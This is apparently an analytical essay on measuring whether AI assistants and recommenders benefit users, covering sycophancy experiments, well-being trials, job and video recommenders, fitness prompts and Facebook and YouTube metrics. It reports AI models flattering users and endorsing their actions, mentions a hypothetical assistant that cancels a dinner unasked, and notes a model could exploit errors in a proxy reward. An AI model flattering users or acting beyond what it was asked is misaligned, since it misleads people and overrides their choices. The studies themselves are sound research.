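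People who had followed the advice agreed more strongly than those who hadn't that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more. The same was true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is about. Without the hobby comparison, a developer would probably conclude from these answers that the advice had worked.

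Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. A more important limit for a system that seeks confirmation is that a filter removed potentially harmful advice that would otherwise have reached 22 participants. Following the remaining advice may have been sensible, and the trial did not measure how often people would have refused bad advice. The off-switch calculations showed that asking is useful only if people do refuse it. Participants had also agreed to a conversation and decided for themselves whether to act on the advice, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant that cancels a dinner unasked.

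### Advice that agrees with people

A chatbot can get better ratings by agreeing with people, without giving better advice. Sycophancy is a model's unjustified agreement with or praise of its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The study also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

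Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table gives the effect of sycophancy as a percentage of the average rating in the group that received criticism.

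| What participants rated | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. People in the live chat also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Trust was 6 to 9 per cent higher. Participants who were told that an answer came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but the answer influenced both groups equally.

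Ratings like these reward a model for agreeing with people, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. It is less clear that the sycophantic answers made the participants themselves worse off. The experiments measured intentions immediately after one session, not whether anyone apologised or what happened if they did. An apology may also benefit the person who receives it more than the person who makes it. In the live chat, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, according to the study's 2025 preprint. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than sycophancy.

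Approval is weaker evidence still when the person who gives it is not the one affected. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 450 cases in which a simulated parent, pet owner or adult child sought advice about someone in their care. When these caregivers asked for a clinically inferior option, the models abandoned appropriate advice 10 to 51 percentage points more often than in neutral conversations, depending on the model. With older patients, whether the patient or their adult child expressed the preference made little overall difference. Another AI model judged the answers, and no real patients were involved. But the calendar assistant faces a similar problem if its user approves cancelling a friend's farewell dinner, because that approval is no evidence of what the friend would lose.

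### Asking better judges

Developers could instead ask people experienced in giving advice to rate the answers. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. For each, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges, who included teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, did not know where each answer came from.

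Participants ranked the AI answers above even the top-voted human replies, and by a wider margin when asked which would probably do the most good in the long term. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. In a second study, revising answers with expert guidance made them less sycophantic but did not consistently make judges prefer them. The two studies had 210 participants in total.

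The judges were predicting long-term benefit, and nobody in the study followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues tested GPT-4o on people who could follow its advice, and found that their well-being improved no more than after a chat about a hobby. The two studies covered different problems, and the Reddit replies might have done no better. Still, even when experienced judges rank advice highly, researchers need to check how people are doing later.

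### After several weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly situations in which they were considering something unwise or had already done it.

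Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more determined to follow the advice. They spent as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The type of chatbot made no difference to emotional well-being. The result for social satisfaction needs some caution because it is small and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory.

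In a separate experiment on single conversations about conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. This is consistent with the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect in the *Science* study, though the two studies measured different attitudes.

Approval can also change with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but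 by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points.

People with the warmer versions also reported more sadness about conversations ending, and this grew over the month. By the end they were more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points out of 100. There was no discernible difference in emotional or social health between people with the warmer and colder versions. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overrate the warmer versions, and one who relied on how often people wanted to come back could do the same.

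In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people had a daily conversation about relationships for five days, some of them with a chatbot that had information about them. Changes in how useful they found the chatbot and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Rising approval therefore does not necessarily mean that an assistant understands its user better.

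An app designed to improve well-being produced more encouraging results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 486 American students. They put some on a waiting list and gave the rest access to Flourish, which asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. After six weeks, students with the app reported better moods than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen more. The app had no significant effects on depression, anxiety or stress.

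The waiting list is a weak comparison, because students may have felt better from expecting the app to help or from having something to do. A comparison group like the hobby group in the British trial would have helped rule this out. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. Even so, the trial shows that a company can test how an app's users are doing after six weeks, as well as whether they like it.

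Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the study did not randomly assign people to use a chatbot, so the link may arise partly because people whose social lives are getting worse turn to chatbots for company.

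The chatbots in all these studies could only talk. An assistant that rearranges someone's week could do much more good or harm, and studies lasting three or six weeks may be too short to detect the effects. For example, if someone lost a place in a choir because of a schedule change, the loss might matter most the following winter.

### A mode trained on later outcomes

If first impressions are misleading, developers could train on later outcomes instead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Their first principle is to change the training objective to reward outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. The second is to let users choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through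 with them and a "coach" challenges them. The third is to avoid paternalism by having the assistant briefly explain any pushback and letting the user overrule it.

They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour is a bad sign. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting reply and may be reasonable the first time. If repeated over several weeks, the reply could stop the person from facing the truth, but a rater who sees one exchange at a time has no reason to mark it down.

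Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain is a score for each reply based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's view or giving emotional support without endorsing what they did. They acknowledge that researchers would need to check these features against real outcomes. A model rewarded for inviting people to consider another person's view might do so even when that person is mistreating them.

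A more resource-intensive option is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, then use its predictions as rewards. This gives the assistant feedback on every reply, but the prediction is another proxy measure, and an assistant trained hard on it could learn to exploit its errors. The most resource-intensive option is to compare whole conversations by their later results, for instance by preferring those after which people report less regret.

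The size of the effects in the trials suggests how much data this would take. A simple trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, and about 6,300 for a difference of 0.05. A large AI company could easily find that many volunteers, but the trial would give one result for each mode, without showing which of a person's conversations had helped. People who disliked a mode might also stop answering the follow-up questions, which would make it look better than it was.

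### Objections to the proposal

Anderson and colleagues want to add a mode, not replace the default of training on ordinary preferences. Some people would defend that default because it produces assistants that are widely useful and don't lecture anyone. Keeping it answers their objection but may leave the new mode with few users. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a survey of 148 students by Kumar and colleagues, many also preferred a friend-like or standard chatbot to a coach for discussing a personal problem.

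Another objection is that long-term well-being is too difficult to measure and that trying to measure it would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measuring it is difficult, and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who consent. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that a small amount of data would be enough. They also want the mode to check for disrupted sleep, trouble at work and growing dependence on the assistant, which could require a lot of personal information.

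A third objection is that any such mode would impose someone's view of a good life. The reply is that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for pushback, and could overrule it or turn the mode off. Anderson and colleagues concede that this does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want these choices audited too. The company would still have to decide which outcomes count as well-being and how much weight to give each.

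Companies might be able to get the same result by changing the product without changing the model's training. Anderson and colleagues doubt it, because training a model to win approval would keep counteracting a button labelled "coach". None of the trials discussed here compared the two approaches over several weeks, so this remains a prediction.

### Whether opting in once is enough

Suppose the calendar user turned on a coach mode in January to request early nights. In March, she mentions the birthday party, and the assistant objects that she has slept badly all week. Her earlier choice clearly matters here. She asked for this kind of challenge, the objection refers to her own goal, and she can still go to the party. Even Mill would have accepted this, since his principle rules out compulsion but allows argument.

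But under the proposal she can overrule the assistant, change the goal or leave the mode, so her later decision takes priority. By opting in, she lets the assistant raise an objection, but not keep arguing after she has answered, and certainly not decline the invitation for her, which would also involve a friend who has not opted in.

The results of Kirk and colleagues are a reason to doubt that she renews her consent every day by leaving the mode on. In their study, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companions without any discernible benefit to their health. They didn't test a coach, but a user who has consulted one about every invitation for three months might also come to feel that she needs it. The mode itself would then be part of the reason she keeps using it.

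Users benefit from being able to overrule the assistant, but they may not catch many of its mistakes. In the British trial, three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem followed the advice, and they were not noticeably more selective when the stakes were high. Following the advice may have been reasonable because it had passed a safety filter. If a coach's advice were worse, its designers could not assume that users would notice.

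Consent would mean more if it covered a particular subject and expired. Permission to comment on late nights, for example, should not extend to the user's choice of friends, and the assistant could ask again after three months. Her answer may depend on when it asks. She may turn the mode off out of irritation during an argument about the party, or leave it on out of habit on a quiet Sunday. With her agreement, the provider could switch the mode off for a few weeks before asking whether she wants it back, so that she has recent experience of life without it. If the provider chose those weeks at random, it could also compare how well she was doing with and without the coach.

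## Field trials of recommendations and health prompts

A small field trial could turn a coach mode on and off at random and compare how its user does in each period. Several organisations have run much larger trials in working services that predict what people will benefit from or respond to, and then only suggest it. The French public employment service suggested job advertisements, a Chinese video platform suggested that users go to sleep, and fitness apps suggested walks. People could ignore these suggestions, so an error should have done them much less harm than a wrongly cancelled dinner.

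### What a job recommendation is worth

Job sites usually train their recommenders to predict clicks, applications or hires. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) argue that none of these outcomes measures how much a recommendation helps the job seeker, and they use a model of job search to work out a measure that does.

In the model, an unemployed person comes across one vacancy at a time and decides whether to apply. The job would be worth *U* to her, and she has a probability *p* of getting it if she applies. Applying costs effort (*k*), and rejection hurts (*R*). She applies if

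$$U + \varepsilon > rV_0 - \bar{R} + \frac{\bar{k} + \bar{R}}{p}$$

Here *ε* is her personal taste for this job, which she knows and the recommender doesn't. The term *rV*₀ is the value of continuing her search, and the bars mark costs adjusted for discounting and for the chance of losing the job later. The last term means that a job she is less likely to get has to be better to be worth applying for. If the two adjusted costs add up to 0.1, this term adds 0.2 to the threshold for a job she has an even chance of getting, and 5 for a job she has a 2 per cent chance of getting.

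The value of showing her the vacancy is then

$$\Gamma = p \times p_a \times m$$

where *p*ₐ is the probability that she applies and *m* is how much she would gain from the job, on average, in the cases where she thinks it worth applying. If tastes follow the same curve as the noisily rational formula, this simplifies to −*p* ln(1 − *p*ₐ), measured in units of how much tastes vary. Three invented vacancies show how the simpler rankings go wrong:

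| Job | Chance that she applies | Chance of getting it if she applies | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One she would love | 50% | 2% | 0.014 |
| One she would like | 20% | 10% | 0.022 |
| One she would barely consider | 2% | 50% | 0.010 |

The second job is worth the most, but a recommender would put the first on top if it ranked jobs by her preferences or by how likely she is to apply, and the third if it ranked them by her chance of success.

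Multiplying the two probabilities also ranks the second job first here, but it ignores how much she would gain from each job. If she were 95 per cent likely to apply for the job she would love, her chance of both applying and getting it would be 1.9 per cent, just below the second job's 2 per cent. But showing it to her would be worth 0.060, nearly three times as much as showing her the second job.

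The model treats all the randomness in people's applications as taste, whereas the noisily rational model treats similar randomness as error. If someone applies for an unsuitable job in a panic, the calculation counts her application as a sign that she would benefit from the job.

### Two experiments with job seekers

The researchers started with two rankings of vacancies. One scored vacancies against what job seekers had said they wanted, mostly their occupation and skills, with some weight on location and pay. The other came from a neural network trained on past hires. On average, the job that the hiring ranking put first came 2,027th in the preference ranking.

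In March 2022 the team emailed 102,314 job seekers in south-eastern France, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten jobs. Each person's list came from one of five rankings, chosen at random. One ranked jobs by stated preferences, one by hiring scores, and three combined the two. The most successful combination took the half of the shortlisted jobs with the best hiring scores and sorted them by preference. People rated its jobs 4.4 out of 10 on average and clicked on 4.9 per cent of them, compared with 4.2 out of 10 and 4.2 per cent for the preference ranking, and 4.3 out of 10 and 4.7 per cent for the hiring ranking. The difference in clicks between the combination and the hiring ranking was well within the margin of error, so the experiment is better evidence against ranking by stated preferences alone than against ranking by hiring scores alone.

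The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and six rankings. One of the new ones predicted which jobs people would apply for. Another, which the team named VADORE.2, predicted hires but also took stated preferences and predicted applications into account. Both led to about twice as many applications as the preference ranking. The researchers then used half of the data to estimate the value of each recommended job, and the other half to compare the rankings:

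| Ranking | Chance of an application | Chance of a hire after applying | Value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| Predicted hires | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| VADORE.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |
| Best possible, according to the model | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100% |

By this measure, VADORE.2 was worth 44 per cent more than the original hiring ranking and nearly four times as much as the preference ranking. It did only slightly better than predicting applications. Bied and colleagues conclude that the gap between what people do and what benefits them was modest in this market, but warn that it could be larger where recommendations influence more strongly who applies.

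The gains are estimated by the model and were not directly observed in the experiment. Only about one recommended job in 10,000 led to a hire. VADORE.2 produced no more recorded hires than the preference ranking, but with so few hires the data are compatible with a large gain or none. When the researchers estimated people's chances of being hired after applying, only VADORE.2's ranking score made a significant difference. This is some evidence that the score works, but it also means VADORE.2 is partly being judged by its own score, which favours it somewhat. Because everyone received recommendations, the experiments can't show whether any of the lists was better than no list.

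### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

A suggestion can also change the system that makes it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

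For one week in spring 2022, the platform slightly boosted these clips in the rankings of a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its users. The boost applied only between one and five in the morning and ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a clip, against 2 per cent of the second.

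The boosted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app in those early hours than the other group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference faded. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, which suggests the randomisation worked.

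Luo and colleagues explain the result as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate.
2. The boost put a celebrity's clip into their feeds.
3. Some of them responded well to it, which gave the recommender new information about their tastes.
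4. The recommender updated its estimates and began to show them more videos of related kinds.
5. Their feeds now suited them better, so they watched for longer, including at night. This continued after the boost had ended, because the updated estimates remained.

The feeds changed in roughly this way. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations in the boosted group than in the other, anime a 2.5 per cent larger share, and books a 2.4 per cent smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already received. People also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, and this increase was spread across nearly all categories. If the clips had simply advertised celebrities, the increase would probably have been concentrated in related categories.

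This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the updates from people's feeds. They report that the feeds of people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content changed most, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The changes in the feeds also look small next to a 15 per cent rise in late-night viewing. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent. Better choices of video within each category could explain more of the effect, but Luo and colleagues cannot fully rule out that the clips made people feel more attached to the platform.

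The randomised comparison is still strong evidence that the campaign increased the late-night viewing it was meant to reduce. Its organisers assumed that less late-night viewing would be good for people, but the recommender optimised for engagement, so it could use data from the campaign in ways that increased viewing. Nobody measured how much people slept or whether they were worse off.

The result also suggests that limiting a system's actions may not be enough. The platform boosted at most one clip per person, about 0.25 per cent of a day's recommendations, but did not limit what the recommender could learn from the response. If the calendar assistant may silence notifications after ten o'clock, its designers should also decide whether it may use the resulting quiet evenings as evidence that its user wants fewer invitations.

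### Randomising every prompt

Fitness apps have the simpler aim of getting people to walk more. In a micro-randomised trial, each person is randomly assigned to get a prompt or not many times a day, whereas an ordinary trial would give prompts to some people and none to others. Researchers can then compare what the same people do with and without a prompt, and see whether the difference depends on the time of day or shrinks over the weeks.

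The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app for adults who sit a lot. Its first trial lasted 42 days and had five decision points a day, from the morning commute to after dinner. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 at each decision point, and the 37 participants had 7,770 possible decision points in total. The app sent nothing if sensors indicated that someone was walking or driving. The main outcome was the number of steps taken in the 30 minutes after each decision point.

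Klasnja, Smith and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to the usual 253, a 14 per cent increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66 per cent, but the effect diminished over time. Suggestions to take a walk worked better than suggestions to interrupt sitting, which had no detectable effect.

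This fading would be expected if people get used to the prompts or find them a burden, as *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) points out. Someone who gets no prompt at lunchtime may have had one that morning and expects another in the afternoon, so the trial measures only what one more prompt adds for people who already receive many. A walk after lunch might also replace one they would have taken in the evening.

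### Algorithms that choose the prompt

If prompts lose their effect with repetition, an app should send them only when they will help. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a later version of HeartSteps in which a learning algorithm decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that such an algorithm cannot experiment freely because too many prompts can make people stop using the app.

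In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) tested an algorithm for choosing daily health messages. They followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group received messages chosen by the algorithm, another received messages chosen at random, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Each day the algorithm could send a message about the person's step count, a motivational message, both or neither. It left out the motivational message only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent under random selection.

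The researchers estimated that daily steps rose over the trial by 606 in the algorithm's group, 59 in the random group and 136 in the third. But the algorithm's group started lowest, and the groups ended close together, at about 3,800, 3,760 and 3,620 steps when these gains are added to the estimated starting points. Some of the apparent benefit may be people returning to their normal level after an unusually inactive start.

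A much larger trial avoids this problem because its groups started at nearly the same level. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no additional prompts. The other three received one a day, chosen either at random, by fixed rules based on a survey of what stopped them exercising, or by a learning algorithm. The algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day, but it had to send a prompt every day.

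| Algorithm's group compared with | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Prompts based on the survey | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

The researchers had planned four main comparisons, all for the second month, and none showed a significant difference. The comparison against sending no prompts did show one, but it was not among the four. An extra 210 steps is about two minutes' walking. Random and survey-based prompts did no better than no prompts in either month, even though the survey asked people directly what they needed. The survey-based rules often sent prompts about using nearby places to exercise, and users' comments suggest that these wrongly assumed there were pavements or stairs.

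People's opinions of the prompts were again a poor guide. In the final survey, 78 per cent of respondents in the algorithm's group said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family who were starting to exercise, but so did 49 per cent of respondents in the group that had received no prompts.

In both trials, the algorithm learned only from steps taken over roughly the next day, so it was not directly penalized for annoying someone who might then ignore it for a month. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions should also reward lasting habits.

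A system could also recommend an outing only if the probability that it will be worth the trip exceeds some threshold, as Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Suppose an app estimates the net benefit of a walk in the park at 1, with a standard deviation of 2. If its errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the walk is worth the trip is 0.69, so an app with a threshold of 0.8 would not recommend it. The paper's other rule compares the outing with the best alternative, since a pleasant walk could still be worse than the choir rehearsal it replaced.

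Uğurel and Yabe test these rules on simulated travellers, partly because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation. They also doubt that services could withhold recommendations at random on a large scale. The HeartSteps and Fitbit trials did withhold prompts at random, which made it possible to estimate the average benefit of the prompts, but not to tell whether a particular walk was good for a particular person.

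### How the suggestions differed

| | Job lists | Sleep campaign | Walking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system estimated | Chances of applying and of a hire, combined into an expected benefit | Which videos people would watch and like | Steps after a prompt, in the versions that learned |
| Strength | One email with ten jobs | At most one boosted clip, then weeks of altered recommendations | From one message a day to several |
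| How to ignore it | Leave the email or the advertisements unopened | Swipe past the clip | Dismiss the message or turn notifications off |

Only the job experiments tried to estimate a benefit to the person. The walking apps used steps as a proxy, which is reasonable for inactive people but doesn't show whether a given day is a good one for a walk. The video platform's recommender did not estimate welfare at all.

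All the suggestions were easy to ignore, which helps explain why most of the effects were small. Being easy to ignore also limits the harm from a bad prediction, since an unsuitable job advertisement wastes a few seconds. But people can ignore only what they see, and a job seeker cannot tell which of several thousand vacancies the ranking left out. Similarly, a viewer who swiped past the sleep clip could not decline the changes to their feed. Recommenders have to put some options first, as Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director does when arranging the food.

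### What short trials miss

If the Fitbit trial had ended after a month, its algorithm would have looked clearly better than random prompts. If the HeartSteps trial had lasted only a few days, the measured effect would have been several times the six-week average. On the video platform, a trial that ended with the campaign would instead have understated the effect, because it would have missed two months of extra late-night viewing.

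Some effects appear only when many people use a system. If a ranking sends hundreds of job seekers to the same vacancy, each has a worse chance of getting the job than the ranking predicted. Bied and colleagues leave this competition out of their model, and a single email to a sample of job seekers would not reveal much of it. On the video platform, the recommender may have learned from the boosted group and changed everyone else's feeds too, which would make the measured effect too small.

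Longer trials lose data because people drop out or stop wearing their trackers. The Fitbit researchers could analyse only 7,711 of their 13,463 participants. Formal withdrawals were most common in the group that received no prompts, so prompts did not obviously drive people away, but those who stayed may still have been unusually receptive. A later HeartSteps trial ran for a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyses ten of its participants, chosen partly because they were missing less than 40 per cent of their data, and people who keep such good records may not be typical.

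Researchers would have to ask participants whether walking more had made their lives better, because even a complete year of step counts would not show this.

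## The record of products tuned to a measure of user benefit

Some large companies ask people what they got out of a product, then tune the product to a measure of benefit. In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around a measure that its chief executive linked to well-being. YouTube counts the minutes viewers say they valued, and in 2025 OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on its users' thumbs-up ratings. Leaks and the companies' own accounts let us compare each measure with the benefit the company wanted it to represent.

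### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's change started from research on how people use social media. Facebook's *Online or Offline, Connecting with Close Friends Improves Well-Being* (2016) linked talking online with friends to better well-being, but found no such link for talking with strangers or reading about other people. *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), a post by two of the company's researchers, described an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those who posted or talked to friends there. According to the post, broadcasting status updates wasn't enough to help, and people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

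In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to stop aiming for relevant content and start aiming for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He told investors that a panel of thousands of people reported which content they had found most meaningful, and that the company designed its systems to match their answers, according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. Internal documents add a cruder measure. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, found that Facebook judged the change by a points system:

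| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes and three significant comments would score 190, while a political post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments from people insulting each other would score 620.

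The research had linked well-being to conversations between close friends, but the points rewarded conversation of any kind, including quarrels. The points did not account for a comment's tone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains why an attribute left out of a measure can get worse as the score improves.

Publishers soon adapted to the measure. In autumn 2018 the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. A Polish political party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the measure. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded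 that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach.

Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and the Polish party was explaining its own conduct, so both had reason to blame the formula. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but clashes over Catalan independence just before that period could account for the rise. The data scientists' conclusion deserves more weight because they had the platform's data and no obvious reason to criticise their employer's formula. A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but the feed could still have made them worse. The change also had benefits. One internal memo reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from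 distant acquaintances.

The welfare claim behind the measure has also lost support. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* reviewed 40 survey studies, which defined active and passive use in 36 different ways. Most of the studies did not find that active use was associated with better well-being and passive use with worse. *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health* pooled 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most of the correlations were below 0.1, so the type of use usually accounted for less than one per cent of the differences in mental health between people. Even a measure that counted only friendly conversation might therefore have done very little for the average user.

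### The other reason for the change

Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people might eventually leave. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, and time on the platform did fall. But the new formula slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Frey and Stutzer described a similar mixture of goals in governments.

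One part of Facebook's formula for meaningful social interactions (MSI), "downstream MSI", promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced its influence for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that this limited false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she reported that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant that Facebook was using MSI to decide whether to correct the faults in MSI itself.

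In 2019 Facebook began asking people whether a post was worth their time and ranking similar posts accordingly. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, argued that such surveys give a fuller picture than engagement because people mostly answer them after their immediate reaction has passed. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

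Users had few ways to object. They could hide a post or, from December 2017, "snooze" a person or page for 30 days, but these controls changed what one person saw without changing the points. In summer 2018 many told Facebook's surveyors that their feeds had got worse, and the public learned of this only from the leak three years later. Partnership on AI adds that Facebook asked its panel which posts were meaningful but never asked users whether meaningfulness was the right thing to measure. It admits that nobody quite knows how to ask a billion people such a question.

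### YouTube's stars

YouTube has changed its measure several times after finding that it rewarded the wrong videos. In a 2021 post about its recommender, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show someone talking about the match. The measure counted each of those clicks as a success. In 2012 the company began to count watch time as well, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

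Watch time is also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Most people don't answer a survey for every video, so the company trained a model on the answers it has to predict the rest. To check the model, YouTube compares its predictions with answers kept out of the training data. This is a sensible check, but it can't show how accurate the predictions are for people who never respond to surveys, because all the answers come from people who do.

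Star ratings for individual videos also don't measure how viewers feel about the total amount they watched. Someone might sincerely give five stars to each of six videos and still wish, at two in the morning, that they had stopped after the first.

A measure in minutes also favours long videos. If a 40-minute video has a 60 per cent chance of a high rating, it offers 24 valued minutes on average, compared with 9 for a 10-minute video with a 90 per cent chance. It is unclear whether YouTube ranks videos this way, because it says its system follows no set formula. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes a YouTube director as saying that the weight on each signal varies between people and devices. Time spent may matter more on a television, and likes more on a phone, where they take less effort.

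YouTube also overrides viewers' satisfaction in some cases. It will not widely recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even to viewers who would be delighted by it, because human evaluators and a model trained on their judgements classify it as "borderline". The override is limited, since viewers can still search for the video, and it rests on a judgement about accuracy and harm that satisfaction surveys cannot provide.

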